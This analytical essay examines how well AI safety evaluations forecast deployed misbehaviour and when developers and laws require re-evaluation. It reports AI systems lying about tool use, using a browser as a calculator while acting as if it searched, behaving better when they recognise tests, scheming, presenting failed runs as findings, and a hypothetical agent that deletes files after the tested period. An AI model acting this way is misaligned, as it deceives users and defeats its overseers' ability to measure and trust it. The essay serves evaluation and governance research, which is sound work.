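Across the releases in the study, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
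| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted a fall to well below GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

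Challenging Prompts, the set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted large changes less accurately than the simulation. When a misbehaviour's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test gave no prediction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Among the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts got 9 right and the simulation 8.

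Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour better than a baseline that assumed they would match GPT-5.2's. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was slightly worse than the baseline's, so the data don't support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

The score was the negative log-likelihood. For a forecast rate p, with K cases among N replies, it is

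−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. This score gives much more weight to common misbehaviours. The error on made-up facts cost the simulation about 70 times as much, relative to the old rate, as it gained from its better forecast on extremism. Without made-up facts, the simulation would have won overall, and without lies about tools it would have lost by far more. The failed hypothesis therefore depends on a few common misbehaviours, and another release could easily give a different result.

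Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which makes the old rates hard to improve on as forecasts. The simulation was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This split favours the simulation in the first group, because the old rate is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every case there. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so the overall figure of 11 out of 20 is fairer.

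The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested on only one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found afterwards that a simulation would have revealed it before release.

### What a correlation of 0.91 means here

Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs (20 misbehaviours for each of three models). The simulation may therefore seem far better than hiring tests, whose validity coefficients are at most 0.5 on the older estimates.

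The two figures aren't comparable. The 0.91 correlation is mostly across kinds of misbehaviour, some of which are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 made up facts in 322 of 100,000 replies and reasoned that it was being tested in about 2. This extremely wide range raises the correlation, while range restriction lowers correlations in hiring.

On a logarithmic scale, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the published real rates. GPT-5.2's old rates predict them almost as well, with a correlation of 0.87, and using them requires no testing of the new model.

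A stricter test is whether the simulation predicted the changes from GPT-5.2. If we divide both the forecast and the real rate by GPT-5.2's rate and take logarithms, the correlation across the 20 misbehaviours is 0.39, or 0.73 without calculator hacking. Both figures may be slightly too high, because noise in GPT-5.2's rates shifts the predicted and real changes in the same direction. The simulation seems to provide some information about how a new model differs from the old one, but much less than we would infer from the 0.91 figure.

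### Old conversations and unrealistic simulation

The forecasts can fail because users have started different conversations since the sample, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product faithfully. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. If r(5.4→5.2) is the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 answers in GPT-5.2's conversations, then

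forecast / real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / real rate].

The first ratio shows the effect of using older conversations, and the second shows the effect of an unrealistic simulation. Suppose the real rate is 20, and the simulation gives 10 on GPT-5.4's own conversations and 12 on GPT-5.2's. The lack of realism halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by a fifth, so the errors partly cancel and the forecast of 12 is 40% too low.

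The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. A perfectly realistic simulation would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that the replies were generated with different software from the product's. They have since corrected this.

That factor of 2.5 is one of the few direct measurements of how much changing conversations can affect a safety forecast. GPT-5.2's conversations came from December 11 to January 31 and GPT-5.4's from March 12 to 26, roughly six to fifteen weeks later. The factor includes changes in what users asked and in the earlier replies, which GPT-5.2 wrote in one set and GPT-5.4 in the other. It is the worst of 20 cases, so the effect was usually smaller. But Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would be as accurate for a new model with major new abilities or tools.

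Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, but for the misbehaviours that varied most, the change between models was larger. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations. System prompt updates and chance may both explain some of the weekly variation. The roughly 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 come to about 27,000 a week. A misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week in that sample, and could easily appear once one week and five times the next even if its underlying rate stayed the same.

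### Forecasts from conversations several years old

Because outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The people who wrote them got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations.

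A 40% larger error is surprisingly small for conversations two to three years old. Age may not explain the whole increase, because WildChat's volunteers may never have resembled ordinary ChatGPT users. The simulation's lack of realism also contributes to both error figures and may hide part of the difference between them.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates of misbehaviour for five OpenAI models. They also ranked the models on each of 18 misbehaviours, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. This average is closer to a hiring coefficient than 0.91 is, because it compares different systems on the same behaviour. With only five models, a correlation can change a lot if two models swap places, but the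 average was well above chance.

Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat forecasts had errors about 37 times as large for misbehaviours related to agents' work, such as promising to continue a task in the background, as for other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviour, most of which they class as agent-related. They may have averaged the errors differently, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Old chats probably forecast these behaviours badly because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and few involve tools.

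### Single replies and coding agents

Each ChatGPT simulation produces only one new reply. The conversation before it may be long, so the method can detect some effects of accumulated context. But it can't show how a user would react to the new model or how the model's mistakes would affect its later replies. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But they were forecasting average rates in chat, where most conversations may be too short for these effects to matter much.

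Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other software that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In separate work on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave GPT-5.4 the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

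The researchers tested the realism by asking a judge model to pick the real run from a pair, one real and one simulated. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this extra help and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the imitator over eight rounds against versions of this judge, so another judge might do better. The original run is also less useful when the new model takes a very different approach, which is when a forecast matters most.

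When GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs in this environment, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in reality. The simulation then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the coding work shows that the simulation is realistic but not that its forecasts are accurate.

### Tests that a model can recognise

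A model that behaves better when it notices a test will make the forecast too optimistic. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of cases it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises every test case, the measured rate will be 0.5%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate after release will be 4.8%, nearly ten times as high.

An old test can also become less valid for newer models if they recognise more of it. If an earlier model recognised only half of the same test, its measured rate would be 2.75%. The newer model would seem to have improved more than fivefold, even if both models behave the same with real users.

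Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by asking fresh copies of the model which one a transcript came from. Separately, they used a monitor to look for reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

| Source of the transcripts | Share GPT-5.2 judged to be tests | Share with reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
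| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The simulated conversations were almost indistinguishable from real ones by these measures. The traditional tests were often recognisable as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions.

When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the mathematics problems as tests, but it rarely reasoned about oversight while solving them. Recognition is a smaller problem for tests of ability, unless the model deliberately does badly, because it still has to find the answer. On the tests for scheming and cheating, the monitors read the model's reasoning and judged that thoughts about oversight often influenced its decisions. This is an estimate, and a direct measurement would compare the model's behaviour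 on the same task with and without the signs of a test.

### Tests that predict other tests

Most studies of predictive validity in AI compare one test with another, since few researchers can measure behaviour after release. Sheahan and Carroll, for example, ranked 11 models by their misbehaviour on WildChat and found a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations. Both rankings could still poorly predict what the models do in real use.

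Agreement between tests is often much weaker. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examined tests designed to give early warning of scheming, in which a model deceives its developers or users to pursue a goal of its own. In May 2024 Apollo built tests of reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know, two abilities that scheming seemed to require. It published direct tests of scheming that December and later compared 22 models' results on both sets of tests.

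The easy versions of the early tests helped somewhat in predicting the scheming results, but the hard versions were useless or even misleading. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocked. Without a hint, it had to notice that something was changing its output, which even very capable models often failed to do. A model that scored zero on this task could therefore still score above zero on scheming.

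Apollo Research concludes that such tests are too unreliable to trigger safety measures in high-stakes cases, and recommends testing the dangerous ability directly where possible. The study is a short research note on one set of tests, and its scheming tests don't separate what models can do from what they tend to do. The study also isn't evidence that the early tests became less valid over time, because they might have predicted scheming just as badly on the day Apollo built them.

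A competition for AI agents shows how unstable rankings can be even between similar tests. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams used the same language model to build agents that diagnose and maintain industrial equipment. The teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then tested the teams' best entries on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar kinds of equipment.

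In the planning track, 20 teams improved how the agent planned its work. Their public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69, but their average score fell from 54 in the public evaluation to 43 in the hidden one. In the execution track, 13 teams improved how the agent carried out a fixed plan. Their average score barely changed, from 55 to 53, but the correlation between rankings was −0.13, and the team that led the public ranking dropped from 73 to 45.

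The execution result is weak evidence that skill doesn't carry over. With only 11 scenarios, each one changes a team's score by 9 percentage points, and a team with a true success rate of 55% has a standard error of 15 points. If all 13 teams were equally good, chance alone could put one at 73% and another at 45%, and their ranking would change on the next test. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, give a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation and call the result only suggestive.

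*Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues that leaderboards should favour agents whose ranking holds up on new kinds of tasks. It cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between the rankings on six agent benchmarks, and a maintenance test in which success fell from 81% to 49% when the requests imitated operators' vague wording. But it has no data on how any of these rankings relate to real outcomes, such as false alarms or how often operators overrule the agent. It is also more pessimistic about rankings than *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which finds across eight agent benchmarks that rankings hold up better than absolute scores.

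### Benchmarks and real work

The research group Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on the group's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

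In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the score is the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets, and that a score of 65% still means the task failed. For example, in an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. A benchmark that checked only whether the experiment ran could easily have missed this.

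The gap between two models isn't enough to calculate a correlation, and it may partly reflect the choice of tasks. The October round of the study had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average gap of 17 points over 11 tasks has a 95% interval of about 0 to 34. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but rates it poor at software engineering.

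Two models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index but three points behind in software engineering. The software engineering score is more useful to a customer who needs a model for that work.

The real-work results went out of date quickly. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, Anthropic's next version scored 17 points higher within about a month and OpenAI's scored the same, so a customer who still treated the two product lines as equal in late November would have been wrong.

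### Situations that tests never reach

Even a perfectly realistic simulation covers only the situations in its sample. Liu argues in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that a model can pass every behavioural test and still be unsafe in use.

Suppose an evaluator tests agents in runs of up to eight hours, but customers run them for twenty. One agent is safe throughout. Another behaves identically for the first eight hours, then starts deleting files. Both produce the same test results, however often the evaluator repeats the test. Under any rule based only on behaviour in the test, an evaluator who certifies the first agent must therefore also certify the second.

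The argument holds only if the test never reaches the dangerous situations, the evaluator has no other reason to rule out the second agent, and she sees only behaviour. In practice, a trained model that works well for eight hours is unlikely to change completely in the ninth, but that is an assumption about how models generalise, and it needs its own evidence. Liu calls such assumptions bridges between the test and real use. An evaluator can also extend the tests, restrict what kinds of model are possible, or use trusted evidence that doesn't come from behaviour. Alternatively, the developer could stop every run after eight hours, so the untested situation never arises.

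Testing can find a dangerous situation that is rare but reachable, given enough trials. If ε is the chance of reaching the situation in one trial, the chance of missing it in n trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/ε trials. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that is about 30 million simulated conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including the failure, while a product with 10 million conversations a day would have about one failure a day.

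OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses targeted tests for rare, severe failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the forecast for this. If one in 10,000 conversations is about explosives, for example, a developer could test 100,000 of them and divide the failure rate by 10,000 to get the contribution of these conversations to the overall failure rate. This would find some rare failures with far fewer tests, but only where the developer already knows which conversations are risky and has examples of them.

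## When current rules require a new evaluation

Company policies and a few laws require developers to reassess systems they have already evaluated. Depending on the rule, they must do so on a set date, after a change in the model or its use, or after an incident. Suppose a developer tests an agent in January on runs of up to one hour. In March, without changing the weights, it lets customers run the agent for twenty hours. A rule about changes in use would require a new test in March, a rule with a six-month interval would require one in July, and a rule that covers only new models would never require one.

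The current rules mostly cover catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, defines severe harm to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The rules would not normally cover a chatbot that starts making up facts more often, however far its behaviour had moved from the forecast.

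### Anthropic's changing interval

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It set a three-month interval for evaluations. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that version 2.0, in October 2024, moved to a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. (Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.)

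Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026) adds that it had finished its latest round three days late and that the delay had improved the results. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

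This is a good reason to test less often, since repeating a test that underestimates a model will only underestimate it again. But it doesn't show how long a result stays valid, because the same argument would have supported a longer interval even if models had been improving twice as fast.

The compute threshold was easier to justify under the original policy, which called for evaluations to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from a dangerous capability. If a model barely passes such a test and is next tested after its effective compute has grown fourfold, it will still be a factor of 1.5 (6 / 4) away from that capability. This argument works only if the margin is sixfold, and Anthropic found that its techniques couldn't establish that with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold requirement but kept the fourfold threshold, without a stated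 margin to support it.

A compute threshold has the advantage of adjusting to the pace of development. In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. A fourfold increase would then take about 3.8 months instead of 7.6. If tests were held every six months, effective compute would grow threefold between them at the normal pace but ninefold at the faster one, exceeding the old sixfold margin.

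The current policy, version 3.4, has no such threshold. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since promised instead to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment, whereas the goals in the company's new safety roadmap are explicitly not hard commitments. Each report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy sets no maximum age for those results, so Anthropic could apparently reprint last year's results for a model that hasn't changed.

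Version 3.4 also allows a report to describe the company's models and activities as they were up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the latest information in the old one could be seven months old by then. Anthropic wants the reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model, and to stay applicable for several months.

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, about six months after the first one. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". In 2024 Anthropic considered the missing safety margin a minimal risk, partly because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly. If it is no longer safe to assume smooth improvement, any fixed interval between evaluations is harder to defend.

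Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than the models already analysed. Small improvements can add up under this rule. If Anthropic released five slightly better models in a row without analysing any of them, it would have to compare the fifth with the last model it did analyse, not with the fourth.

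The comparison works less well when the model stays the same and its use changes. The policy's threshold for dangerous misalignment depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. But if Anthropic gave an already analysed model much wider access, the policy would not clearly require a new analysis before the next regular report. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, did require one assessment after a change outside the model. After upgrading its safeguards, the company had to assess the model's capabilities again to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards.

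### OpenAI's tests and reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing mainly to releases. OpenAI says it evaluates its most advanced models during development and before deployment, and will publish the findings with each frontier release. Because releases have become more frequent, it plans to rely on evaluations it can run quickly, with "periodic deeper dives" to check that they are sound. The framework sets no interval for these deeper checks.

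An uncertain result can also lead to a new evaluation. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might have reached Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity risk in the framework. It then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that Astra had reached that level, which requires stronger safeguards. A developer that waited for the next scheduled test would have had to decide on safeguards with weaker evidence.

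OpenAI introduced further checks that autumn. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would add a check during training, although OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and its guidelines a first attempt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also recounts an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

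The *Frontier Governance Framework* has the widest set of triggers. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must update its report on a model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The duty includes a new assessment of the risks before the report is updated.

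OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules.

The exception for unchanged capabilities makes the six-month check a weak protection against changes in use. Suppose a model's weights and capabilities stay the same from January to July, but hundreds of customers connect it to software that controls power stations. The July check could end without an update because the capabilities haven't changed. The general rule about increased risk would still apply, but only if OpenAI's monitoring had found the new connections and OpenAI had judged that they mattered.

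OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations after updating a model or when it suspects that the risks have changed, but this wording doesn't commit it to running them.

### What the laws require

OpenAI's six-month check comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code also suggests points at which developers should run lighter evaluations. Developers can define these points by time or training compute, but also by who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses to answer, and what tools and permissions it has. The Code comes closer than either company's policy to listing the changes that can make an evaluation outdated, although it lets developers choose the points.

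California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer's framework.

| What happens | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI under the EU Code | California's SB 53 |
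|---|---|---|---|
| A date arrives | Publish a risk report every 3–6 months | Decide every 6 months whether to update the model report | Review the framework every year |
| The model changes | Analyse a significantly more capable or riskier model | Reassess the risks if capabilities materially change | Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model |
| Its use changes | No separate trigger | Reassess if use or integrations materially increase risk | No separate trigger |
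| An incident occurs | No separate trigger | Reassess after a serious incident | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days |

OpenAI assesses its framework at least every 12 months to check that its procedures are still adequate and up to date. This doesn't require testing the models again, so a framework with sound procedures could pass even if every model's evaluation results were a year old.

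New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This short deadline helps the authorities respond, but a developer can meet it without rerunning any evaluations.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. How well these audits keep evaluations current will depend on whether auditors examine the age and relevance of the test results or only check that the developer followed its framework. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, which focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with the same instructions could approve a developer that repeated a test of one-hour runs, as its framework required, while its customers were running agents for twenty hours.

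### Rechecks for employees and pilots

By contrast, under section 5K of the US *Uniform Guidelines* on hiring tests, an employer who has properly shown that a test is valid for a job need not run another study until the evidence is due for review. The section sets no fixed date for that review. To decide when it is due, the employer has to consider changes in the job and the labour market, and how the original study established validity.

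This approach avoids pointless studies of jobs that have stayed the same. But someone has to notice when a job changes, and employers have little reason to look for evidence that their own tests are out of date. Hulin and colleagues proposed retesting people periodically, which would catch changes in their abilities without anyone having to notice them first. Retesting would not detect changes in the job, and changes of that kind were the larger cause of declining validity among the students Dahlke and colleagues studied.

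Airline pilots have both fixed rechecks and rules based on events. Under the standard US rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months, and must also have passed a check or completed approved simulator training within the past six. Both intervals are twice as long for other pilots. The difference seems to reflect the captain's greater responsibility, since captains' skills presumably don't fade twice as fast as their co-pilots'. An AI developer could similarly recheck an agent that controls a chemical plant more often than one that sorts invoices, even if both evaluations lose accuracy at the same rate.

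Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. This rule depends on recent flying, so a captain who passes a check in January can still be barred from carrying passengers in May after a long absence. Changing to a different type of airliner requires new training and a new check, even if the last check was recent.

The regulations cite no measured rate of skill loss for these intervals, but they let an airline lengthen some of them with evidence. In an alternative programme, an airline designs its own training and collects data on how its pilots perform. The cycle of training and checks starts at no more than 24 months, and regulators can extend it to as much as 36 if the airline shows that this is warranted. An AI developer could similarly start with frequent evaluations and test less often only after several forecasts had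 proved accurate.

### Longer runs, memory and new users

None of the triggers in Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* specifically mentions longer runs, saved memory or a change in who uses a system. OpenAI's wording about "use or integrations" is broad enough to cover all three, but only when they materially increase a catastrophic risk. The *Preparedness Framework* lists Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction, among the subjects OpenAI wants to research further. This treats long runs as an ability of the model and doesn't require a new test when customers start giving the same model longer tasks.

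Neither company gives a measured rate at which its evaluations go out of date. Anthropic's reasons for its interval are the quality of the tests and the work of preparing reports, while OpenAI's six months follow the EU Code. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a level of self-improvement at which a full model generation's progress could take as little as four weeks. At that speed, models would advance about six generations between half-yearly checks. Each release would still get its own tests, but a half-yearly decision about older models would reflect far less of what people had learned to do with them.

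Despite this lack of evidence, the *Frontier Governance Framework* already provides a record where better triggers could be written. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The developer in the January example could write there that its evaluation covers runs of up to one hour, with no saved notes and no access to email. Allowing twenty-hour runs in March would then clearly break a written condition, so nobody would have to argue about whether the change was material.

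## How to work out a re-evaluation interval

OpenAI's six-month check and Anthropic's reports every three to six months aren't based on a measured rate at which evaluations go out of date. To justify an interval, a developer has to decide how inaccurate a forecast it can accept, or estimate the harm an outdated forecast would cause. The inputs in the calculations below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

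### Setting a minimum validity

A developer can set the lowest validity coefficient it will accept and retest before the coefficient falls that far. Suppose an evaluation starts with a validity of 0.60 and loses 5% of what remains each month. After t months its validity is 0.60 × 0.95ᵗ. Setting this equal to a floor of 0.45 and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(0.45 / 0.60) / ln 0.95 ≈ 5.6 months.

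If the developer uses the evaluation to choose the best of several agents, the expected gain is proportional to the evaluation's validity, as it is for hiring tests. A validity floor of 0.45 then keeps three-quarters of the original gain.

The answer depends almost entirely on the 5%, and nobody has measured that rate for AI agents.

| Validity lost per month | Time to fall from 0.60 to 0.45 |
|---|---|
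| 1% | 29 months |
| 2% | 14 months |
| 5% | 5.6 months |
| 10% | 2.7 months |
| 20% | 1.3 months |

The interval also depends on the shape of the decline. Suppose validity falls from 0.60 to 0.57 in the first month. If it is declining towards zero, it reaches the floor after 5.6 months. If it is levelling off at 0.40, it takes 8.5 months, and if it is levelling off at 0.50, it never reaches the floor.

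Even the starting correlation is uncertain. A correlation of 0.60 across 100 agents has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.71. If the correlation falls by 5% a month, it could reach the floor in anywhere from ten days to nine months.

The closest thing to a measured rate comes from Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*. They studied one agent that conducts job interviews by video, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. They estimated how fast the agent's reliability changed for reasons the company's software release records didn't explain. At that rate, after about five weeks the uncertainty about the agent's current reliability would be as large as the biggest change they saw around any release.

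Zhang and Esposito call this figure imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts. It describes the level of one agent's performance rather than a correlation across agents, so it doesn't belong in the table above. The agent also improved over the period, so an old evaluation would have understated its performance.

In this model, the variance of the forecast error grows by the same amount every week, so the typical error grows with the square root of time. If the original evaluation was accurate, a developer who can accept twice the error can wait four times as long, or about twenty weeks instead of five.

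### Balancing the cost of tests against undetected harm

Reliability engineers have a different way to set an interval for equipment that can break without anyone noticing, such as emergency generators. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter, sets out the standard assumptions: failures occur at random, only a check reveals them, and engineers replace a failed unit as soon as they find it. It also assumes that checks take no time and don't affect the chance of failure.

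For an AI system, the equivalent of a failure is a harmful change, such as a new set of instructions that leads an agent to delete files without asking. Suppose such changes arrive at a rate of λ per month, each costs L per month until someone finds it, and a full evaluation costs C. If the developer tests every T months, it spends C/T a month on testing. A change that arrives at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next test, so undetected changes cost λLT/2 a month. The total is

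K(T) = C/T + λLT/2.

The derivative, −C/T² + λL/2, is zero when

T = √(2C / (λL)).

With C = $200,000, λ = 0.1 and L = $1 million, the best interval is two months.

| Months between tests | Testing, per month | Undetected harm, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 6 | $33,000 | $300,000 | $333,000 |
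| 12 | $17,000 | $600,000 | $617,000 |

Testing twice or half as often as the best interval requires raises the total by only 25%. Because of the square root, a developer would have to misjudge λ by a factor of four to make an error that large. The interval set by the validity floor is much more sensitive to errors in λ, since overestimating the rate of decay fourfold makes it about four times too short.

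The formula is an approximation. It allows several harmful changes to accumulate, while the textbook's exact equations allow only one failure at a time. With the same inputs and no repair cost, those equations give an interval of 1.9 months to minimize the total cost up to the first detection, and 2.1 months to minimize the average cost per month.

The approximation works only when the interval it gives is short compared with the average time between failures. Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, considers a machine that earns $1,000 a day while it works, fails about once in 100 days, and costs $90,000 to inspect and $5,000 to replace. The square-root formula gives an inspection every 138 days, and the owner would lose about $140 a day on that schedule. The best interval, 468 days, yields a profit of about $9 a day. In the AI example, two months is short compared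 with the ten months between harmful changes, so the formula works well.

For most products, λ also varies over time. *Inspection Policies* gives an approximate method for this case, which amounts to using the current rate in the formula. If harmful changes are four times as likely in the month after a big launch, the interval should be one month. In a quiet period with a rate of 0.025, it should be four months.

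The formula doesn't work for irreversible harm. If an agent could help someone release a pathogen, finding the problem a month later doesn't limit the damage to one month's worth, so the developer has to test before making the change.

### When a test misses the problem

Suppose each test has a probability p of catching a harmful change that is present. It takes 1/p tests on average to find it. The first comes after T/2 on average, and each further one adds T, so the average delay is T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − ½). The best interval becomes

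T = √(C / (λL(1/p − ½))).

If p is one half, the average delay is 1.5T and the best interval falls from two months to about 1.2 months. The total cost rises from $200,000 to about $346,000 a month. A test that cost twice as much but caught everything would cut the total to $283,000 a month, with an interval of 2.8 months. Better tests can therefore be worth more than more frequent ones, as Anthropic argued when it lengthened its interval.

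This calculation assumes that each test has a fresh chance of finding a problem that earlier tests missed. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for schedules when tests can miss failures and take time. But a test that catches half of all harmful changes may do so because it always finds one kind and never the other. Repeating it sooner won't reveal the second kind. In that case, only the detectable half should count towards λ, and the best interval is 2.8 months rather than 1.2. The other half goes on causing harm until something else reveals it. A developer who knows only that the test catches half of known problems can't tell which interval is right.

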